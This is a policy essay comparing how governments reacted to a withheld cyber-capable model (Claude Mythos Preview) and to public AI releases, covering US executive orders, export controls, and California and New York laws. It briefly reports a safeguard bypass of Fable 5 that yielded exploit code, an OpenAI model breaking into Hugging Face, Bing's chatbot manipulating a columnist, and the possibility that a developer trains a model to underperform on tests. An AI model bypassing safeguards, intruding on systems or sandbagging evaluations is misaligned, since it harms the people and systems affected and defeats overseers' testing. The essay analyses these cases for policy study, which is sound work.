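Governments reacted faster to Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, than they had to ChatGPT. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Britain published its own test results within a week, and President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models 56 days after the announcement, but the order imposed no duties on developers. The US government's only binding action that summer came three days after Anthropic had released a version of the model to everyone, and it restricted one company for less than three weeks. The episode is good evidence that governments can recognise a danger without public access, but it has not yet shown that they make lasting rules without it.

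### What Anthropic withheld and what it disclosed

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests.

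Anthropic disclosed a lot about the model it withheld. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it described a few that maintainers had already fixed. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Experts could check these examples without access to the model. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, codes that would let it prove later what it had known in April.

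Still, the claim came from the company that sells the model, and hardly anyone outside the partner organisations could test it.

### Authorities with access and without it

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute published its results six days after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

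The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The institute also explained the limits of its results. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers along the way. Neither network had human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could therefore say that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. Two days after the results came out, the British government wrote to business leaders.

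Britain could move this quickly because the institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these skills were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. British officials therefore knew about the trend well before Anthropic's announcement, but the letter to business leaders came only afterwards, which suggests that publicity prompted the government to act.

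Anthropic was also discussing Mythos Preview with American officials when it announced the model. By then it had worked with the government for nearly two years on testing models before release.

EU bodies, central banks and finance ministers discussed Mythos Preview that spring without being able to use it. They could warn banks and ask the developer questions, but they couldn't measure the danger or scan their own systems with the model. They could read the British institute's results, which it had published online.

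Companies already had duties under EU law for general-purpose models, but only for models they place on the EU market. Withholding a model from Europeans may therefore also keep it outside EU regulators' authority.

The first and most useful information came from the authority that had restricted access and its own testers. Public access played no part in this. I think the testers' experience mattered as well as their access, because a government without experienced testers would have learned much less from the same model in six days.

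### From the May draft to Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing restraints on AI developers, but it began to change course within a month of the announcement. In late April the White House's cyber office held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the security risks of advanced models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments use. At about the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone.

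On 5 May, day 28, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the draft and had reportedly heard objections from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology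 executives.

According to press reports that Gizmodo summarised, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Gizmodo also relayed a simpler explanation, that the leading chief executives could not come to the signing. If the first account is right, competitive pressure cut the government's review time by two thirds, even though the model that had prompted the order was not on general sale.

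Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also known as Executive Order 14409, tells agencies to strengthen their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. It also has a procedure for new models:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects military networks, helps develop a classified set of tests of a model's hacking skills. Its director decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
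2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

The order's 30-day period comes before a model is released even to trusted partners. If the order had been in force in April and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before Apple or JPMorganChase received it. Under the order, restricted access is therefore the government's normal way of learning what a new model can do.

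All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money.

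Its scope is also narrow. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports his proposal and notes that Biden's revoked order had included tools for finding the kinds of risk that now worried officials. By June 2026 the government was quickly building a weaker, voluntary version of the reporting duty it had dropped seventeen months earlier.

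### Three days of public access

On 9 June, Anthropic released two more models, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with some of its safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead.

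Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and that a US official later confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

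The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, including some competitors' models, so others could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, the government shut down a product over something people could already do with older models.

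The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are gains for safety, but the company can withdraw them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

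Defenders of public release can fairly cite this sequence of events. The government knew for two months that a powerful model was in restricted use and issued no binding order to its maker, then issued one within three days of a public release. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT also depended on the product being public.

But a partner's researchers, not ordinary users, found the bypass, and they could presumably have found it in a test before release. The release itself had also created the danger that worried officials. Once the department lifted the controls, the directive left no rule in place for the next model.

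The directive also harmed other countries. Many allied governments were by then using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security, and they lost it overnight along with everyone else. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged". Restricted access gives a foreign government information only as long as the developer and the developer's government allow it. Public access is normally less likely to be withdrawn, but Fable 5's public users lost theirs the same evening.

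### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when this happened. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners, and Altman said publicly that the government had asked for this. The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

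The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its interpretation fits the facts. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration used another power to take a model off the market, and the next developer to launch asked the administration before releasing its model. Anthropic itself believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process.

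Informal control of this kind is quick and may prevent some harm, but it is not a binding rule in the sense that matters here. Developers cannot look up what they must do, courts cannot easily check whether officials applied the same standard to two companies, and the next president could end the practice.

### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finalised the testing framework on 1 August, day 116, within Trump's deadline. Officials went through it with selected companies three days later and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the meeting, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how it worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials had not let attendees photograph or scan the document at the meeting, so even the attendees were largely relying on memory.

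Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to telling companies that they know a new frontier model when they are making one. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. These are sensible precautions, and among the few reported provisions that apply to internal deployment. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, not early versions, so the precautions would miss much of the time when a company's own staff may be using a dangerous model.

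The framework excludes open models, so a developer could avoid review by releasing a model openly, even though an open release can't be undone. This exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release, such as when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

Even the criteria for joining are unclear. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know which models were included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported (*White House framework for testing AI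 models remains hidden*, 2026). The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Classifying the tests themselves makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model or the names of the agencies in charge. The secrecy also makes a public warning less useful, because legislators can't improve a scheme they haven't read.

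A developer can withhold a model without withholding information about it. Britain's institute published detailed results on Mythos Preview, and explained their limits, while the public still could not use the model. The American government, however, was weakening its best source of similar information. In the week of Fable 5's release, Gizmodo reported on a White House directive that curbed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department testing unit that shares information about models' capabilities with the public.

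### The bills in Congress

Several proposals for federal law followed the announcement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. In July it was still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes what seems to be the same draft as bipartisan and says it would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. A suspension could weaken safety rules in states that already have them, depending on which laws it covers and how strict the federal duties turn out to be.

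By August, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had been formally introduced. The Center for American Progress calls them early attempts to set clear procedures for frontier models and to define a power to restrict a model temporarily. A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026, eight months after the announcement. Congress often takes longer than that, so it is too early to conclude that the warning failed. Still, the lack of legislation so far follows the pattern set after GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

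Some of the ideas also predated Mythos Preview. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 House bill that would have required evaluations of certain models before deployment. A proposal was again ready, as Kingdon would expect, but it has not yet won a majority despite the warning.

### Are 56 days and 334 days comparable?

Trump signed his order 56 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, while Biden's Executive Order 14110 came 334 days after ChatGPT's launch. Measured by these two orders alone, the government acted about six times as fast on the model withheld from the public, but the comparison looks different when it includes other steps.

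| Step by the US government | Days after ChatGPT's launch | Days after Mythos Preview's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments or testing agreements | 233 | 28 |
| Executive order covering frontier models | 334 | 56 |
| Order restricting a particular model | None in the first year | 66 (lifted on day 84) |
| General duty on frontier developers | About 424 | None by day 242 |

Biden's executive order required developers to report safety tests from about day 424, while Trump's only told agencies to design a scheme that companies could choose to join. The closest equivalent in 2023 to Trump's order is the set of voluntary commitments from day 233. The voluntary framework of 2026 was ready on day 116, so by that measure the government was about twice as fast in 2026, rather than six times as fast.

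Trump's order was also much easier to write. It has a little over a thousand words, nearly all about cybersecurity, while Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers much besides frontier models. Trump's officials could also borrow from Biden's order, and the Congressional Research Service finds that some of the tasks in the two are similar.

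The starting dates aren't equivalent either. By 7 April, some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks and Anthropic was already talking to officials. If those talks began a month before that, the delay was nearer 90 days than 56. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the order's approach in the ten weeks before 30 June, which means from about 21 April. The order was signed six weeks after that date, including a twelve-day delay when the White House postponed the ceremony.

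This comparison has only one case on each side, and the two presidents involved had opposite views of regulation, so it can't establish that withholding a model speeds governments up. It is still evidence against the claim that withholding one necessarily slows them down.

### Why did governments move so quickly?

One reading is that safety governance doesn't need public access. Nobody outside the chosen organisations could use a Mythos model until 9 June, and by then Britain had tested one, the Commerce Department had signed agreements with three more developers and Trump had signed his order. This is close to decisive evidence that governments can recognise the risks of a model without public access to it. It is weaker evidence about binding rules, because there are none yet.

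The test was also imperfect because the public could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-June. Britain's institute found that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had "substantially exceeded" the already steep trend in hacking skills. Later American decisions may therefore have been partly a response to models already on sale.

Another possibility is that years of public access had prepared governments for this. By 2026 ministers already knew what a language model was. Britain's institute existed partly because of ChatGPT, and without the institute there would have been no test results on day 6. I find this convincing as an explanation of where the capacity came from, but less so as an explanation of American policy. Trump revoked Biden's order, the rule that would have been most useful in April 2026, even though Americans had been using ChatGPT for more than two years.

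Even if earlier releases did prepare governments, that is a stronger argument for the releases of 2022 and 2023 than for the next one, because an institute that already exists can test a model that hasn't been released. In this case, the officials who understood the new model best were those who had tested it in private. This counts against a reply that supporters of iterative deployment could make, that only regular releases keep officials' understanding up to date as models improve.

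The remaining explanation is that governments responded mainly to the announcement and the nature of the threat. This fits the timing, because British testers had measured the trend by February but the government wrote to businesses only in April. It fits the content of the American order even better, because Anthropic had demonstrated a danger to computer systems and the order deals almost entirely with them. If officials had been responding to a general understanding of AI built up over years of use, the order might also have covered biological weapons or loss of control.

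Government agencies were also already responsible for dealing with cyberattacks. The order gives its main tasks to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency, which all have staff and procedures for this kind of threat. Even a critic attributes much of the government's response to the announcement. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for what the government then did to Anthropic.

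An alarming announcement alone is not enough to convince people, as the sceptical response to GPT-2 showed in 2019. In 2026, the software's maintainers could confirm the flaws because they had repaired them. Large companies had also used the model, and a government laboratory had independently measured its skills. GPT-2's dangers were mostly predictions, so people could confirm much less.

That makes Mythos Preview a favourable case for withholding. A developer can safely describe a software flaw once someone has fixed it. But if a developer withholds a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, it can't publish the evidence in the same way, so officials without access would have to take much more of the warning on trust.

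## Which risks does public use bring to regulators' notice?

Public use draws regulators' attention to harms that users suffer or can see, and governments have acted quickly on several of these. It has drawn much less attention to severe risks. The American state laws on catastrophic harm came mainly from researchers, advocacy groups and an expert report, which relied on evidence that ordinary users rarely see. ChatGPT probably made legislators more willing to listen, so public access may have helped these laws pass sooner, but it contributed little to their content.

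### What users can see

An ordinary user can notice that a chatbot is giving a child bad advice, that a fake nude of a classmate is going around, or that a cloned voice has tricked a relative out of money. Victims can complain, sue and testify, and existing laws often cover these harms. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission announced 18 days later that the existing law on such calls applied to AI-generated voices. Italy's privacy regulator had used an old law in much the same way in 2023.

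Visible risks don't always lead to restrictive rules, though. People can see AI changing their jobs, but Chueri and Törnberg found that 55% of the responses to AI at work proposed by members of parliament were for supporting adoption and investment, and only 22% were for regulation or restriction.

Severe risks are harder for the public to notice. Someone who gets help with a biological weapon will not report the model, and most other people couldn't tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Signs of loss of control have come mostly from developers' own tests, and users can't see how developers use models internally. In 2026, governments learned about the latest cyber risk from a model the public could not use.

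A partial exception came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Millions of people read about a leading company failing to control its product. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, but the incident does not seem to have led to any binding rule on loss of control.

### Companion chatbots and SB 243

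Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

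The California senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, about 100 days after the lawsuit. There is little doubt that Setzer's death prompted it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), describes the death at length and includes a statement from Padilla that cites it as evidence of the danger to children. Garcia testified at several hearings. When the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3.

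The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. That was 673 days after Setzer's death and 336 days after Padilla introduced the bill. Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators must:

- have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
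- tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for those minors;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The rule is binding, although the reporting duty has not started yet.

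Regulators probably learned from public use that people can become emotionally dependent on AI models, which a testing team would have struggled to discover. Such dependence takes months to develop and affects some people far more than others, so a test lasting a few weeks can easily miss it. The committee's analysis quotes OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which says that early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, such as a remark about their last day together. OpenAI thought these cases looked benign and called for research over longer periods. Government Technology reports a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and says that teenage use was a major motivation for Padilla.

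Still, use on that scale did not produce a law until a family had sued, and the law was not especially strict. The March 2025 version of the bill would have required regular outside audits, banned design tricks such as unpredictable rewards, and given every user the three-hourly reminder, but none of these provisions survived in that form. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it might amount to a ban on minors using them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

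New York enacted a companion chatbot law before SB 243, earlier in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Padilla's office therefore overstates slightly when it calls SB 243 the first law of its kind in the United States.

The federal government reacted too. On 11 September 2025, 16 days after the Raine lawsuit was filed, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. FTC (2025) describes the orders as part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. They did not require the companies to change their products.

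### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In May 2025, people began to notice that it would edit photographs of women to put them in underwear or bikinis. Governments seem to have done little then. By the end of December, making these images had become a craze, and newspapers around the world reported on it in the first days of January 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the craze resulted in at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

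| Official step | Date | Days after 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French ministers report the images to prosecutors | 2 January | 1 |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demands an explanation from X | 5 January | 4 |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 9 |
| Malaysia blocks Grok | 11 January | 10 |
| Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 12 January | 11 |
| The Philippines blocks Grok | 16 January | 15 |
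| British offence of creating intimate images comes into force | 6 February | 36 |
| Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok broke privacy law | 11 June | 161 |
| EU ban on "nudification" tools takes effect | Early December | About 335 |

These are some of the fastest government actions in the history of AI regulation. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reported the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, which cut off a leading company's chatbot within two weeks of the story breaking. The blocks were also brief, and all three countries had restored access by 1 February after promises of better safeguards.

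Most of the early steps relied on powers that governments already had. Ofcom (2026) was investigating under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Parliament had enacted the new British offence in June 2025, but the government had not yet brought it into force. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), says that the Grok controversy prompted the government to act. A minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, and on 6 February it became an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to request one. The scandal therefore brought an existing law into force sooner, perhaps by several months. The offence applies to the person who makes or requests the image, so it does little to regulate how a company builds its model.

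Canada's parliament was already considering a criminal justice bill when the scandal broke. In spring 2026, committee members amended it to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images. The outcry led to changes in an existing bill, much as ChatGPT's release had led to changes in the draft of the EU's AI Act.

Regulators learned little about the capability itself from Grok's public release. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, Ofcom had already fined the operator of one for poor age checks, and a tester could have found Grok's problem in a few minutes. The release added victims and pressure, and the pressure focused on what people could see. Grok was posting images publicly in reply to users on X, and the company restricted those replies first. Grok's separate website and app, where researchers found far more graphic material, went on producing sexualised images of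 real people.

Investigations take longer to finish than to open. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the Grok case in October 2026, nine months after it began. The EU's Digital Services Act already required large platforms to assess and reduce risks of this kind, so Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has.

### SB 1047 and the case for acting without victims

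The main American laws on severe risks have a different history. In September 2023, the California state senator Scott Wiener published an outline of a bill on the safety of frontier models. He introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". These were mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

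No such harm had happened, and the bill's supporters did not say that it had. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, publicly supported it. Wiener has said that the idea grew out of conversations with AI founders, engineers and researchers in San Francisco, which he represents. These supporters and advisers fit Kingdon's description of a community of specialists who have a proposal and are looking for an opportunity to advance it.

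ChatGPT may well have created the political opportunity for the bill. The conversations took place as the chatbot was becoming famous, and a state legislature would very likely not have spent a summer on the bill in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. But none of the critical harms listed in the bill came from people's experience with ChatGPT.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and so might give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence of how AI systems were developing. OpenAI had also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. A bill about harms that have not happened yet is easy to oppose by asking for evidence. Padilla did not have that problem because he could bring a bereaved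 mother to the hearing.

### The expert report, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom said he would seek advice from outside experts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The report argues that governments should use experiments, simulations and the history of other technologies as well as experience. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. In one of its historical examples, tobacco, huge numbers of people smoked for decades, but public use did not bring out much of the best evidence of the danger, which was in the companies' own files. The final version also says that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown since the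 draft three months earlier, based partly on what developers had reported from their own tests.

The experts recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, similar to those for medicines and aircraft. But they relied on testing and disclosure to argue for acting on severe risks.

Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, in July 2025 to follow the report, whose ideas also appear in the bill's opening findings. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban.

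| Bill | Introduced | Main duties on large developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | February 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits, reasonable care | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

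SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must write a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The law doesn't set a safety standard for models, so a company that wrote a weak framework could easily comply.

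SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use inside the company. This duty is the clearest sign that the bill came from expert argument, because the public could not have complained about a model that only the developer's staff had used.

By chance, SB 53 and SB 243 took effect on the same day, 1,128 days after ChatGPT's launch. Counting from SB 1047, Wiener's first full bill, the severe-risk law (SB 53) took 694 days, about twice as long as Padilla's chatbot law (SB 243). Most of the difference is due to one veto, so it does not show a general rate. Both of Wiener's bills passed the Senate by wide margins, with SB 1047 winning its first vote there 32 to 1 and SB 53 its last 29 to 8.

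On both chatbots and severe risks, Newsom vetoed a strict bill and signed a milder one. Visible victims helped the milder chatbot bill pass on its first attempt but did not prevent the veto of the strict one. A law on severe risks could pass without victims, as long as credible experts had explained why lawmakers should not wait for people to be harmed.

### Biological tools that few people use

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind announced the breakthrough version on 30 November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. In the analyst's study of regulatory delays, none of the four jurisdictions had a binding rule aimed at this kind of tool by the end of 2025, 61 months later, the longest delay of the six milestones.

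DeepMind published AlphaFold's code in July 2021, and anyone can look up the predicted structures for free. So public availability alone does not attract regulators. Most people have no reason to use a protein model, would not understand its output, and have never heard of one hurting anyone.

AlphaFold itself probably needs no special rule, since its benefits to medicine are large and no known attack has involved it. The worry is stronger for related tools that design new proteins. In the Paraphrase Project, researchers used one of these, EvoDiff, to redesign known toxins into thousands of variants that might still work. They then checked whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would recognise them. One screening tool caught only 23%. After the researchers worked with the suppliers on a fix, detection rose to about 97%. They found the gap and helped close most of it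 without any public incident, but the fix was voluntary.

The closest thing to a binding rule on biological AI models was a clause in Biden's 2023 executive order. It required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences to the government if training used more than 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. AlphaFold's training used far fewer. The clause came from specialists' concern about biological weapons, not from users, and it ended when Trump revoked the order. SB 53 does not replace it, because biological design tools are generally much smaller than the models that law covers.

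### Do visible harms help with severe risks later?

Defenders of public release can answer that laws on visible harms make it easier to pass laws on severe ones later. Regulators gain staff and experience, legislators learn how AI works, and campaigners form alliances. Padilla told the Senate that SB 243 would become the "bedrock for further regulation".

So far, he and others have built on it mostly by regulating chatbots further. His follow-up bill, SB 300, tightens the rules on sexual content for minors. The committee heard it on 13 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 243 took effect, and industry groups objected that nobody had yet seen how the first law worked. The institutions also don't overlap much. Chatbot operators report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while frontier developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and receiving counts of crisis referrals does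 not teach health officials to assess biological weapons risks.

The evidence for alliances is better. In 2025, concern about visible harms helped keep the way open for a state law on severe ones. That summer, Congress considered a provision that would have pressed states to stop enforcing their AI laws for years, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Child safety groups were among the loudest opponents, and Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had been negotiating partly because she feared it would leave children unprotected. Had the provision passed, it could have deterred California from adopting SB 53, its law on severe harms, three months later.

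That alliance may not last. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them but leave child safety laws alone. Such a compromise would satisfy many of the people who defended the states' powers in July, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would lose some of their most effective supporters.

Visible harms may instead use up the little time legislators have for AI. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned of a moral panic. Ambrose's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, generally favours light regulation, but the count is still large compared with the two state laws on catastrophic risk. These bills also occupy lobbyists. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write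 AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape the bills' wording to exempt some of their key products.

In Congress, bills on children and chatbots have moved further than the frontier bills that followed Mythos Preview. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals to protect children online, including from chatbots, after the House passed its own package.

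This shows that legislators find child safety easier to agree on, but it may not have pushed severe risks aside, since the frontier bills might have stalled anyway. California passed SB 53 and SB 243 within days of each other, with different authors and little sign that the bills competed for time. A full-time legislature with a large staff can probably handle both subjects. Child safety is more likely to crowd out severe risks in Congress, which passes few technology laws and may treat a package on chatbots and children as its AI law for the session.

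## Does release mainly produce hype, adoption and competition?

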